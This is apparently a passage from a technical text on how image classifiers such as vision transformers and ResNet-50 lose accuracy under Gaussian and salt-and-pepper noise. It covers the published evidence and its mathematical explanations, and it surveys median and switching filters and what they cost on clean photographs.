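Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, turn each patch into a list of numbers and combine information across patches over many layers. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested 1,174 published image classifiers, many of them vision transformers, on ImageNet photographs before and after adding Gaussian noise. They added the noise themselves, so the results are not ImageNet-C scores, but with so many models, they could compare networks that differ in only one respect.

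The models in the next table all split 224 × 224-pixel images into 16 × 16-pixel patches. "AugReg" is a training recipe that uses strong data augmentation and regularisation, which discourages the model from memorising the training images.

| Model size | Pretraining data | Training recipe | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with Gaussian noise | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | ImageNet-21K | AugReg | 75.46% | 40.34% | 35.1 |
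| Small | ImageNet-21K | AugReg | 81.39% | 62.43% | 19.0 |
| Base | ImageNet-21K | AugReg | 84.53% | 71.19% | 13.3 |
| Large | ImageNet-21K | AugReg | 85.84% | 76.62% | 9.2 |
| Base | 1,000-category ImageNet only | AugReg | 79.15% | 62.21% | 16.9 |
| Base | ImageNet-21K | original | 81.79% | 60.91% | 20.9 |
| Base | ImageNet-21K | later AugReg version | 85.10% | 74.50% | 10.6 |

Larger models lost less accuracy under noise. The large model was only 1.3 points more accurate than the base model on clean images but 5.4 points more accurate under noise, and the tiny model lost almost half of its correct answers. For the base model, adding the larger ImageNet-21K collection raised accuracy under noise by 9 points, while changing only the training recipe raised it by 10 to 14 points. The recipe therefore mattered at least as much as the extra data, as it had for ResNet-50.

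Kim and colleagues conclude instead that patch size and picture size mattered significantly more than model size. They base this on how each model's rank among the 1,174 changed when noise was added, but rank can mislead. Among base models trained only on the 1,000-category ImageNet, the one with 32 × 32 patches climbed 506 places under noise and the one with 16 × 16 patches climbed 375. Yet their accuracy fell by nearly the same amount, 16.5 and 16.9 points respectively, and the model with the larger patches was still 3.8 points less accurate under noise. It climbed further because it started near the bottom of the list, at place 1,075.

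Their finding about picture size is stronger. In all twelve pairs they list, the version for 384 × 384 pixels lost more accuracy points to noise than the one for 224 × 224 or 256 × 256. In nine of the twelve, it was also less accurate on noisy pictures, despite being more accurate on clean ones. One base model with the original recipe fell to 54.9% at the higher resolution and to 60.9% at the lower one.

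Kim and colleagues also trained two versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in whether an early layer shrinks the picture by max pooling, which keeps the highest value in each small neighbourhood, or average pooling, which keeps the mean. Average pooling gave higher accuracy under Gaussian noise on all five datasets, by between 0.7 points on bird species and 15.8 points on aircraft types. These experiments are better evidence about design than comparisons of published models, because both versions were trained the same way, but they used small specialised datasets rather than ImageNet.

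*NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) reports results for impulse noise on ImageNet-C itself. Without adaptation, a small vision transformer labelled 33.0% of the noisy pictures correctly and a large one 63.7%. Each figure is based on 512 pictures, so its standard error is about 2 points, far too little to explain the gap. Such studies usually test only at severity 5. If this one did, the large model labelled almost two thirds of the pictures correctly even though 61% of the pixels had at least one wrong colour value. ResNet-50's 23% is an average that includes the four milder severities.

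Murphy and colleagues mainly wanted to improve a trained network while it is in use. They found that corruption shifts the network's internal representations of all pictures in partly the same direction. Their method estimates this shared shift from the incoming pictures and subtracts it before the last layer assigns a label. With a single batch of 64 pictures, it raised the average accuracy of a base-sized vision transformer on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2%. The method needs no labels and doesn't change the network's weights, but it uses the corrupted test pictures, so its scores should be compared with those of other adaptive methods, not with those of networks that don't adapt during testing.

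### CLIP and self-supervised models

The vision transformers in the table were trained on labelled photographs. CLIP was trained to match pictures from the web with their captions, and DINOv2 was trained on pictures without labels or captions (self-supervised training). Both were trained on many more pictures than ImageNet contains, so one might expect them to handle noise well.

The evidence is mixed and mostly concerns Gaussian and shot noise. Kim and colleagues found that CLIP's vision transformers were less robust to Gaussian noise than those trained on labelled photographs, which they attribute mainly to how CLIP rescales colour values before the first layer. In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) report that CLIP's accuracy falls visibly from severity 3 for Gaussian noise and from severity 4 for shot noise. They saw similar drops with DINOv2 and with SigLIP, another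 model trained on pictures and text. For all three models, they trained only a small classifier on top of the unchanged pretrained model, so the results also depend on that classifier.

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) compares CLIP and DINOv2 directly. However, its nine disturbances include Gaussian noise but not impulse noise, and it measures how much a model's internal description of a picture changes, not how often the label is wrong. OpenCLIP H's 67.0% in the comparison with GPT-4o shows only that a large model of this type can do well on average over all the corruptions.

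### Impulse noise on smaller pictures and handwriting

Two recent tests outside ImageNet suggest that good results with Gaussian noise do not carry over to salt-and-pepper noise. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) tested a base-sized vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Its accuracy was 96.0% on clean pictures, 91.5% with Gaussian noise and 62.0% with salt-and-pepper noise on 10% of the pixels. *HOLE* also tested ResNet-50, whose clean accuracy was 89.5%, and reports that both kinds of noise disrupted its internal representations substantially more than the transformer's.

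Noise at 10% is harsh for such small pictures, so the 34-point loss is not directly comparable with the ImageNet-C results for large transformers, though it looks worse. YAMLE's version of the corruption code limits impulse noise to 7% for 32 × 32 pictures, because a speck covers a larger part of the object than it does in a 224 × 224 photograph. The two noise types in the experiment may also have differed in ℓ2 distance, so the gap between 91.5% and 62.0% cannot be attributed entirely to the type of noise.

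*uTHCD-C* compares several modern designs on handwriting, all with nearly equal accuracy on clean images. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 30, or about 0.12 on a scale of 0 to 1 if the pixel values run from 0 to 255.

| Network | Type | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 97.82% | 97.81% |
| Swin | transformer | 97.57% | 97.57% |
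| VGG16-BN | convolutional | 97.00% | 96.44% |
| EfficientNet | convolutional | 97.77% | 84.69% |
| RegNet | convolutional | 97.73% | 68.35% |

The best and worst networks under noise are both convolutional, and a VGG-family design from the previous decade did better than EfficientNet and RegNet. Knowing only whether a network is convolutional or a transformer therefore does little to predict its accuracy under noise. Three of the networks lost almost no accuracy under Gaussian noise, perhaps because handwritten characters are much simpler than photographs. Under impulse noise, however, all the architectures had low accuracy, including those three.

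## Why noise that people can see through changes the prediction

ImageNet-C measures how much accuracy classifiers lose under noise, but it doesn't explain why they lose it even though salt-and-pepper noise at a density of 10% leaves 90% of a photograph's colour values unchanged. Part of the explanation is that a classifier adds up a very large number of small quantities, and the noise alters thousands of them at once. A classifier simple enough to calculate by hand shows this.

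### A linear classifier under salt-and-pepper noise

Suppose a classifier only has to choose between "cat" and "dog". It multiplies each of the n = 150,528 colour values by a fixed weight, adds the results and adds a constant b:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

A positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". The images with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is flat for this classifier. The ℓ2 distance from an image to the boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by ‖w‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

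If noise of density p hits each colour value separately, a value x becomes on average

E[x′] = (1 − p)x + p/2.

At p = 0.1, black becomes 0.05 on average, white becomes 0.95 and mid-grey stays at 0.5. On average, then, the noise lowers the contrast, as if somebody had blended the photograph with a uniform grey image. The average score is the same blend:

average score = (1 − p) · s(photograph) + p · s(grey image).

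If the grey image scores about zero, 10% noise shrinks the average score by a tenth, which doesn't change the label. But if the classifier gives the grey image a strong "dog" score, the loss of contrast alone can change a weak "cat" prediction to "dog".

Individual noise patterns also scatter around this average. The variance of a single value is

Var[x′] = p/2 − p²/4 − p(1 − p)·x(1 − x),

which comes to p/4 for mid-grey and p/2 − p²/4 for black or white. The draws are independent, so their variances add up across the image. For a mid-grey image, the variance of the score is (p/4)·‖w‖². Taking the square root and dividing by ‖w‖ gives the typical distance by which the noise moves the image towards or away from the boundary:

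typical movement = √p / 2.

At p = 0.1 this is about 0.16. The noisy image lies about 61 from the original, but almost all of that distance runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect on the score. The remaining 0.16 can change the label if the original image was close enough to the boundary. If no small group of weights dominates, the sum of the many independent contributions roughly follows a normal distribution. In that case, about 16% of noise patterns change the label of an image 0.16 from the boundary, and about 1% change the label of an image 0.37 away.

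Suppose all the weights have the same size, some positive and some negative, and ‖w‖ = 1. Each weight is then about 0.0026, and one speck on a mid-grey image changes the score by 0.0013. Noise at p = 0.1 alters about 15,053 values. Their effects mostly cancel, so the score typically changes by about 0.0013 × √15,053 ≈ 0.16. Somebody who knew the weights could use pepper where the weight is positive and salt where it is negative. The same number of specks would then change the score by 0.0013 × 15,053 ≈ 19. About 285 specks chosen this way, fewer than 0.2% of the colour values, would change the score by 0.37.

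Noise on whole pixels changes this result because the three colour values of a pixel change together. If their weights are equal, the typical movement grows by a factor of √3, to about 0.27. If their weights add up to zero, as they would in a classifier that only compares colours, a black or white speck on mid-grey has no effect.

### From an error rate to the nearest error

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this geometry to connect errors on randomly corrupted pictures with errors caused by small adversarial perturbations. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately. The paper used Gaussian noise, for which the linear calculation is exact.

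Take a clean picture x₀ that a linear classifier labels correctly, at distance d from the boundary, and add Gaussian noise of strength σ to every value. However many values the picture has, its movement towards the boundary is a normal random number with standard deviation σ. The classifier errs when this movement exceeds d. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal number is below t. The error rate is then μ = Φ(−d/σ), and solving for d gives

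d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For error rates below one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative, so the distance is positive. In Ford and colleagues' example, the classifier gets 1% of noisy pictures wrong at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away.

This formula doesn't include the number of values, n, but the typical distance from the original to a noisy picture, σ√n, grows with it. The table adds a row for 224 × 224 pictures to the two cases in the paper.

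| Picture | Number of values | Typical distance of a noisy picture | Distance of the nearest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three values | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 5.54 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 38.8 | 0.23 |

If a picture has three values, the nearest error is slightly farther from the clean picture than a typical noisy picture is, but with 150,528 values it is about 167 times closer. A classifier that is right on 99% of heavily noisy pictures can therefore misclassify a picture very close to the clean one, even if its decision boundary is flat. For salt-and-pepper noise on a mid-grey image, the same formula holds approximately with √p/2 in place of σ.

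### How well the formula fits real networks

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula still applies. For each test picture, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies received a wrong label. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly makes small changes to the picture in the direction that worsens the network's answer. They did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained on clean pictures or with Gaussian noise, and for a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples.

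Most results lay close to the straight line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than its performance in noise would suggest. The search stopped at a distance of 1, and PGD can miss errors, so the true distances may be smaller than measured.

The fit can be rough, as it was for one ImageNet photograph of a panda. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one fairly close to that, at 0.189. But an attack that could use any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, where the network labelled the image "indri", a kind of lemur.

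The fit is an observed pattern, and Ford and colleagues also report an exception. An adversarially trained network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, withstands small perturbations but performs badly in noise. With pepper noise at a density of 0.2, it labelled 27.5% of the digits correctly, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network appears to have learned to round grey values to black or white. Rounding removes small changes but leaves pepper specks in place because they are already black.

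There is less evidence for pepper noise on natural pictures. Ford and colleagues drew a few two-dimensional slices through the space of possible pictures, each containing a clean picture, a PGD error and an error caused by pepper noise. They present these as examples of the same phenomenon, but did not repeat the systematic comparison of distances for pepper noise.

### A bound that holds for every classifier

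A mathematical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, gives a related result that doesn't assume a flat boundary. Start again from a picture x₀ and add Gaussian noise of strength σ. If the classifier errs on a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy pictures, then

median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The inequality becomes an equality when the errors fill everything on one side of a flat boundary. Any other arrangement with the same error rate puts errors at least as close to the typical noisy picture. At σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, half of all noisy pictures must therefore lie within 0.23 of an error, however the classifier is designed.

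To see how close real networks come to this bound, Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy versions of each test picture and ran PGD on each version. All five networks were already close to the bound, so their errors can move substantially farther from the noisy pictures only if there are fewer errors. Even with noise as strong as σ = 0.6, a distance of 5 requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

The theorem applies to noisy pictures and guarantees nothing about the clean one. A classifier could err only on pictures more than 38.96 away from the clean photograph. With σ = 0.1 and 150,528 values, about 1% of noisy pictures lie beyond that distance. The median noisy picture would be about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem allows, while the clean photograph would be almost 39 from the nearest one. The PGD measurements indicate that real networks don't behave like this, but the theorem doesn't imply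 it.

The theorem also does not cover salt-and-pepper noise, because the isoperimetric bound relies on the exact shape of the Gaussian distribution. The linear calculation carries over approximately, because it needs only many independent contributions.

### Noise at high spatial frequencies

The geometry applies regardless of how a network calculates its scores. Other researchers have looked for causes inside the network or in the features it uses. Their evidence is strongest where they changed the supposed cause and measured accuracy again, and weaker where they only found a correlation.

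One explanation is that the noise can easily outweigh the photograph at high spatial frequencies. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine texture and sharp edges (high frequencies). Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, whereas the random scatter of salt-and-pepper noise has, on average, equal energy at every frequency, because the noise hits each position independently.

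Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, first checked whether high frequencies contain anything a classifier could use. They trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. A network given only the high frequencies still labelled 50% of the pictures correctly, although people could hardly see anything in them. A network given only the low frequencies, which made the pictures look like blobs of colour, was more than 30% accurate. Fine detail is therefore useful for classification, but this experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary network depends on it.

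They then added one wave pattern at a time to the ImageNet validation images, always at the same ℓ2 distance of 15.7. The network trained on clean photographs was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and some patterns pushed its accuracy below 30%. Because the size of the change was fixed, the difference in accuracy must come from the frequency.

They also trained ResNet-50 with a filter in front of it. A low-pass filter keeps low frequencies and a high-pass filter keeps high ones, although the high-pass filter in this test removed only the very lowest frequencies. The table shows average accuracy over the five severities.

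| Filter before the network | Clean | Impulse noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 42.1% | 57.2% | 44.5% |
| Low-pass | 70.8% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 34.7% |
| High-pass | 75.0% | 37.4% | 64.6% | 49.1% |

Yin and colleagues generated the corruptions in memory, so the 42.1% is not comparable with ResNet-50's 23% on the benchmark's stored files. The comparison between rows still supports their explanation, because low-pass filtering helped against noise but hurt under fog and reduced contrast, which mainly affect low frequencies, while high-pass filtering did the opposite.

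However, the gain against noise was small considering how much noise the filter removed. The low-pass filter kept a square of 45 × 45 frequencies, about 4% of those in a 224 × 224 picture, so it removed about 96% of the scatter's energy. Impulse noise still lowered the network's accuracy by 23 points, compared with 34 without the filter. The network had trained only on low frequencies, which may have made it more sensitive to the noise that remained there. High-frequency noise therefore causes some of the errors, but removing it doesn't fully restore accuracy.

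Yin and colleagues also found a case their explanation fails to predict. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network with random noise that had the same frequency content as fog, its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Two disturbances can have the same average spectrum and still look very different, because the spectrum leaves out how the waves line up to form shapes.

### Aliasing when a network shrinks its feature maps

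Convolutional networks repeatedly halve the width and height of their feature maps, the grids of numbers that each layer computes. Many do this by keeping only every second value or the largest value in each small block. If a row alternates between 1 and 0, keeping every second value can leave only ones, so fine stripes become uniform brightness. This effect, called aliasing, can turn high-frequency noise into a low-frequency pattern that later layers can't distinguish from part of the object.

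In *Wavelet Integrated CNNs for Noise-Robust Image Classification* (2020), Li, Shen and colleagues replaced these steps with a wavelet transform. It splits a feature map into a smooth version of half the width and height and three maps of fine detail. The network discards the detail maps. The simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, turns a block of four values a, b, c and d into a smooth value of (a + b + c + d)/2, or twice their average. The researchers trained the altered networks on clean ImageNet photographs, and the change added no trainable parameters.

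| Network | Impulse-noise CE, original | Haar wavelet | Cohen 2.2 wavelet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.3 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| ResNet-34 | 84.9 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.9 | 70.1 | 65.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.8 | 78.9 | 77.7 |

The best of ten wavelets lowered ResNet-50's error score under impulse noise to 71.7, raising its average accuracy on those images from about 24% to 34%. Its accuracy on clean images also rose slightly. VGG16 became barely more robust to noise.

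Retraining a modified network is a test by intervention, but another result in the same paper makes it doubtful that aliasing was the main cause. Li and colleagues also built a ResNet-18 that averages the smooth map and the three detail maps. With the Haar wavelet, the four maps sum to 2a, so their average is a/2. This version therefore keeps one value in four without smoothing, which is the procedure that causes aliasing. Yet its average CE over the three noise types was 83.2, compared with 89.0 for the original network and 80.9 for the version that smooths, so more than two thirds of the improvement appeared without protection against aliasing.

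Some of it may come from removing max pooling, and some from differences in training. The scores for the original networks come from ready-made PyTorch models, whereas Li and colleagues trained the wavelet versions themselves. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, retraining alone changed ResNet-50's mCE by about 4 points.

### Pooling and the first layer

Kim and colleagues isolated the effect of pooling more cleanly, although their accuracy figures are for Gaussian noise. Averaging k values with independent noise of variance σ² reduces the noise variance to σ²/k. Taking the largest value instead gives a result that is too high on average, because the largest value tends to be one that the noise has raised.

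Salt specks make this bias easy to see. On a mid-grey picture with 10% noise, only 5% of the values are salt, but taking the maximum of each 2 × 2 block would turn 18.5% of the blocks white. Averaging would change the value of a block with one speck by only 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real networks pool feature maps instead of raw pixels, so these numbers only illustrate the difference.

Kim and colleagues compared max and average pooling in ResNet-50 with a third method, which keeps one fixed value from each block and so neither averages nor takes a maximum. On noisy pictures, the third method was more accurate than max pooling on some of the five datasets and less accurate on others. It was less accurate than average pooling on all five, so the benefit of average pooling seems to come from the averaging itself.

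A second experiment, which compared four published variants of ResNet-50, fits the pooling explanation less well. Two of the variants use average pooling in their later layers, and on photographs of aircraft they reached 29.9% and 30.4% under noise. The other two reached 26.1% and 5.5%, although both shrink their feature maps the same way. Some other design difference must account for that 20-point gap, which is much larger than the one Kim and colleagues attribute to pooling.

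Their explanation for the first layer uses the same principle. A filter that averages a square of k × k pixels gives each a weight of 1/k², so the variance of the noise in its output falls to

k² · (1/k²)² · σ² = σ²/k².

Doubling the width of the filter reduces the noise variance to a quarter. This holds for any independent noise with equal variance, so it also applies to the variance of salt-and-pepper noise on a mid-grey area, with p/4 in place of σ². In ResNet-50, larger first-layer filters and smaller images improved accuracy under Gaussian noise after retraining. But the proof assumes that the filter suppresses high frequencies. An edge-detecting filter subtracts neighbouring pixels, so widening it doesn't reduce the noise in the same way.

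### How CLIP rescales colour values

Most networks subtract a constant from each colour value and divide by another before the first layer. Many vision transformers trained on labelled photographs divide by 0.5, and CLIP divides by about 0.26 to 0.28. Kim and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much a change in the input can alter a network's output, and this limit is up to 1.91 times as high with CLIP's constants as with 0.5.

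The proof alone doesn't show that CLIP is more sensitive, because the division enlarges the photograph as much as the noise, and smaller weights in the first layer could compensate for it. Kim and colleagues' experiment is more informative. They fine-tuned six CLIP models on photographs of cats and dogs, once with CLIP's constants and once with 0.5. Using 0.5 raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 6.5 to 21.6 points.

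A similar transformer pretrained on the labelled pictures of ImageNet-21K still did better, at 92.6%. The new constants closed a third to two thirds of each CLIP model's gap to that transformer. The rescaling matters for these fine-tuned models, but other differences in pretraining must explain the rest of CLIP's weakness under noise.

### Outdated batch-normalisation statistics

Batch normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. For each feature map, it subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ:

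normalised value = (z − μ) / σ.

During training, the network calculates μ and σ from the current batch of pictures. Afterwards it normally uses fixed estimates from the training set, which are wrong for noisy pictures. On a mid-grey image, noise adds (p/4)·‖w‖² to the variance of a first-layer filter's output, as it did to the score in the linear example. Later layers then receive values outside the range they were trained on.

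Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recalculated the statistics from corrupted pictures, without using any labels or changing the network's weights. With few pictures available, they blended the old and new values:

μ = N/(N + n) · μ(training) + n/(N + n) · μ(corrupted),

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of corrupted pictures and N sets how much weight the training statistics keep.

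| Statistics used by ResNet-50 | mCE on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
| From training only | 76.7 |
| Adapted to a single picture | 71.4 |
| Adapted to 8 pictures | 65.0 |
| Adapted to all 50,000 pictures | 62.2 |

*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently reports that the same method makes networks substantially more robust to corruption.

Changing only the statistics raised ResNet-50's average accuracy over all 15 corruptions from 39.2% to 50.7%, which is direct evidence that outdated statistics cause some of the errors. The model's clean accuracy is 76.1%, so the new statistics recovered about 31% of the loss. As a control, Schneider and colleagues mixed all corruptions and severities together, so that no common shift remained to correct. The error rate then fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%, which supports the explanation.

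Schneider and colleagues go further and suggest that shifted means and variances explain most of the loss. Their evidence is a positive correlation between how far a corruption moves these statistics and how many errors the network makes. But even after they corrected the statistics, the size of the original shift still predicted the remaining errors. A large shift may simply be a sign of severe corruption, which also destroys information that correcting the statistics cannot restore.

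Batch normalisation is not the underlying cause either. ResNet-50 versions without it had mCEs of 72.0 and 72.4, only slightly better than the standard network and much worse than the adapted one. Schneider and colleagues suspect that noise also shifts the internal values of these networks, but that the shift is harder to correct because no layer stores it separately.

New statistics did not help networks that had already seen enough varied pictures. They lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. For the same design pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, the mCE barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and for a larger version it rose from 45.7 to 47.3.

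## Removing the noise with a filter before classification

Recalculating the batch-normalisation statistics recovered about a third of the accuracy that ResNet-50 had lost on corrupted images, but it left the specks in the images. A filter is meant to remove them before the image reaches the classifier. Filtering needs no access to the network, so it also works with a closed service such as Google's in 2017. A median filter is the usual choice for salt-and-pepper noise.

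### The median of nine values

A 3 × 3 median filter does the same thing at every position in the picture:

1. It collects the value at that position and its eight neighbours.
2. It sorts the nine values.
3. It writes the fifth, the median, into a new picture.

For a colour photograph, software usually filters the red, green and blue channels separately. At the border, part of the filter's window lies outside the picture. In *Feature Squeezing*, a paper on detecting adversarial perturbations, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) fill the gap by mirroring the picture along its edge.

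Suppose a 3 × 3 window on a dark grey wall contains eight values of 50 and one white speck of 255. The median, the fifth value in sorted order, is 50, so the speck disappears. The median depends only on the order of the values, so a speck of 255 has no more effect on it than a value of 51. The average would be (8 × 50 + 255)/9 ≈ 73, and since the speck lies in nine windows, an averaging filter would turn it into a 3 × 3 patch of lighter grey.

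On a textured surface, the specks affect which original value the filter picks. If a window contains k pepper values, and there are fewer than five pepper and fewer than five salt values, the filter outputs the (5 − k)th smallest of the remaining original values. With three pepper values and no salt, for example, it outputs the second smallest of six, which is usually a little too dark.

### How often the median itself is a speck

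On a surface that is neither black nor white, the output is black if at least five of the nine values are pepper, and white if at least five are salt. Each value is pepper with probability p/2 and salt with the same probability. Both cases cannot occur in one window, so the failure probability is

2 · Σ C(9, k) · (p/2)ᵏ · (1 − p/2)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of nine. In a 5 × 5 window, the filter fails if at least 13 of the 25 values are pepper or at least 13 are salt.

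| Noise density p | Failures, 3 × 3 window | Failures, 5 × 5 window |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.007% | practically none |
| 27% (ImageNet-C, severity 5) | 0.70% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 1.1% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 9.8% | 0.67% |

At a noise density of 10%, the 3 × 3 filter would leave about 10 black or white values in a mid-grey picture of 224 × 224 pixels, compared with about 15,053 before filtering. At low densities, the probability of such failures grows roughly with the fifth power of the noise density p. Doubling the density from 10% to 20% makes them about 27 times as frequent.

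These probabilities assume that the specks fall independently. A faulty sensor row or a burst of transmission errors puts many wrong values side by side, so a small filter window can fail even if only a small share of the image is damaged.

### Fine detail and window size

A median filter removes real details as small as a speck of noise along with the noise. A straight line one pixel wide supplies only three of the nine values in a 3×3 window centred on it, so the filter erases the line. It also removes the outermost pixel of a right-angled corner, because only four of the nine values in that pixel's window belong to the object. A straight edge between two large areas survives, because each pixel beside it has six of the nine values on its own side. The filter may therefore erase a cat's whiskers but keep the outline of its body sharp.

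Larger windows can remove denser noise but also erase more detail. A 5 × 5 window erases straight lines up to two pixels wide, and an 11 × 11 window erases lines up to five pixels wide.

Xu and colleagues also used a 2 × 2 window, which preserves more detail. Four values have two middle ones, and they chose the larger, so the output is white whenever at least two of the four values are salt. At a noise density of 10%, this filter would produce a black or white value at about 1.4% of positions on a grey surface, more than 200 times as often as the 3 × 3 filter.

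### Replacing only the specks

At 10% noise, a plain median filter recalculates every value, even though nine tenths of them are still correct. A switching filter changes only the values it identifies as specks. In *Image Restoration in Non-Linear Filtering Domain using MDB approach* (2022), the filter applies the median of a 3 × 3 window if the centre value is corrupted. The simplest test for corruption is whether the value is exactly 0 or 255. On a clean photograph, a filter using this test alters only pure black or pure white values, so it should reduce accuracy much less than a plain median filter does.

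A switching filter can also leave detected specks out of the median. It then has no usable values only if all eight of a speck's neighbours are specks too, which is the case for about 0.4% of specks at 50% noise and about 17% at 80%. *Fast restoration of natural images corrupted by high-density impulse noise* (2011) therefore repairs dense noise over several rounds, and values far from any intact one take more rounds.

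The weak point of filtering is detecting which pixels are noise. The same paper reports that traditional salt-and-pepper filters fail when the impulses take a range of dark and bright values instead of exactly black and white. For example, a filter that tests only for 0 and 255 would miss a noisy pixel with a value of 250. The paper's method instead uses the whole image to estimate which values are impulses.

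Researchers have also trained neural networks to remove impulse noise, usually on pairs of noisy and clean pictures. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *A Convolutional Neural Networks Denoising Approach for Salt and Pepper Noise*, first apply a switching filter that uses information from other parts of the picture, then improve the result with a convolutional network. *Convolutional Neural Network with Median Layers for Denoising Salt-and-Pepper Contaminations* (2019) builds median operations into the network itself. *Deep Learning based Switching Filter for Impulsive Noise Removal in Color Images* (2019) uses a network only to find the damaged pixels. The network found nearly all of them, so better detection would have helped little. Most of the remaining error came from filling them in with values guessed from their surroundings.

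These papers evaluate a filter by how closely its output matches the original picture. A close match is only weak evidence that a classifier will label the filtered picture correctly.

### What filtering costs on clean photographs

Xu and colleagues measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when every picture, including the clean ones, passes through a filter. They used MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, for ImageNet and a DenseNet for CIFAR-10. They also tested non-local means, which searches a larger area for patches that resemble the one around a pixel and averages them.

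| Filter | ImageNet, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 94.8% |
| Median, 2 × 2 | 65.4% | 89.3% |
| Median, 3 × 3 | 62.1% | not given |
| Non-local means | 65.4% | 91.2% |

The 3 × 3 median filter lowered MobileNet's accuracy by 7.6 percentage points, a loss of about 11% of its correct answers. The 2 × 2 filter lowered it by 4.3 points. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the 3 × 3 filter lowered accuracy by only about half a point, probably because thick strokes on an empty background contain little fine detail. The unfiltered MobileNet's accuracy is 69.7% in the filter comparison but 68.4% elsewhere in the paper, so the comparison may use only a subset of the validation images.

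Part of this loss could arise because the network had never trained on filtered pictures. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) tested a network trained on them. On Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, accuracy still fell from about 59% to about 55%. On another set of natural photographs it fell from about 85% to 81.6%, although on a selection of 20 Caltech categories it rose from 36.6% to 39%. The network was weak to begin with, so the exact figures may not apply to a modern classifier, but they suggest that training on filtered pictures doesn't always make up for the lost detail. ResNet-50 likewise lost 5.4 points on clean pictures with the low-pass filter of Yin and colleagues, even after retraining.

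An operator who filters every upload has to set this cost against the benefit on noisy pictures. If a filter loses c points on clean pictures and gains g points on noisy ones, it raises overall accuracy only if the share of noisy pictures exceeds

c / (c + g).

If a filter lowers accuracy by 7.6 points on clean pictures and raises it by an assumed 30 points on noisy ones, more than a fifth of the pictures would have to be noisy for the filter to improve overall accuracy. For a switching filter that loses 0.5 points on clean pictures, the same assumed gain would put that threshold below 2%.

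### Accuracy on noisy pictures

Goodman and Wei's network for four animal categories improved from 50% to 95% accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise. They compared median filters with Gaussian filters, which replace each value with a weighted average of the values around it. Median filters gave higher accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise, and Gaussian filters gave higher accuracy on Gaussian noise.

The best median window was 11 × 11, surprisingly large for pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. It may have worked because the four animals differ in overall shape and colour. Goodman and Wei also used filtering to alter the training pictures, so the network had probably learned to classify smoothed ones. A filter this large erases lines five pixels wide, so it would probably remove detail that a classifier needs to distinguish the 120 dog breeds in ImageNet.

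In the paper that introduced ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a filter on all 15 of the benchmark's corruptions. They placed non-local means in front of ResNet-50 and set its strength for each picture from an estimate of the noise, so that clean pictures would hardly change. The mean corruption error still rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect the filter removed fine detail even from pictures without noise. Only three of the corruptions are types of noise, so slight extra blur on the other twelve could outweigh any gain. They report only the average, so the result doesn't show whether the filter helped against impulse noise.

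Another kind of preprocessing, contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE), lowered the error. It evens out brightness within small regions of a picture while limiting the increase in contrast. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned ResNet-50 on pictures treated this way for five epochs (passes through the training set). The mean corruption error fell to 74.5, and the clean error fell from 23.9% to 23.6%. They don't report results for a model fine-tuned for as many epochs on untreated pictures, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

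### A filter for the wrong noise

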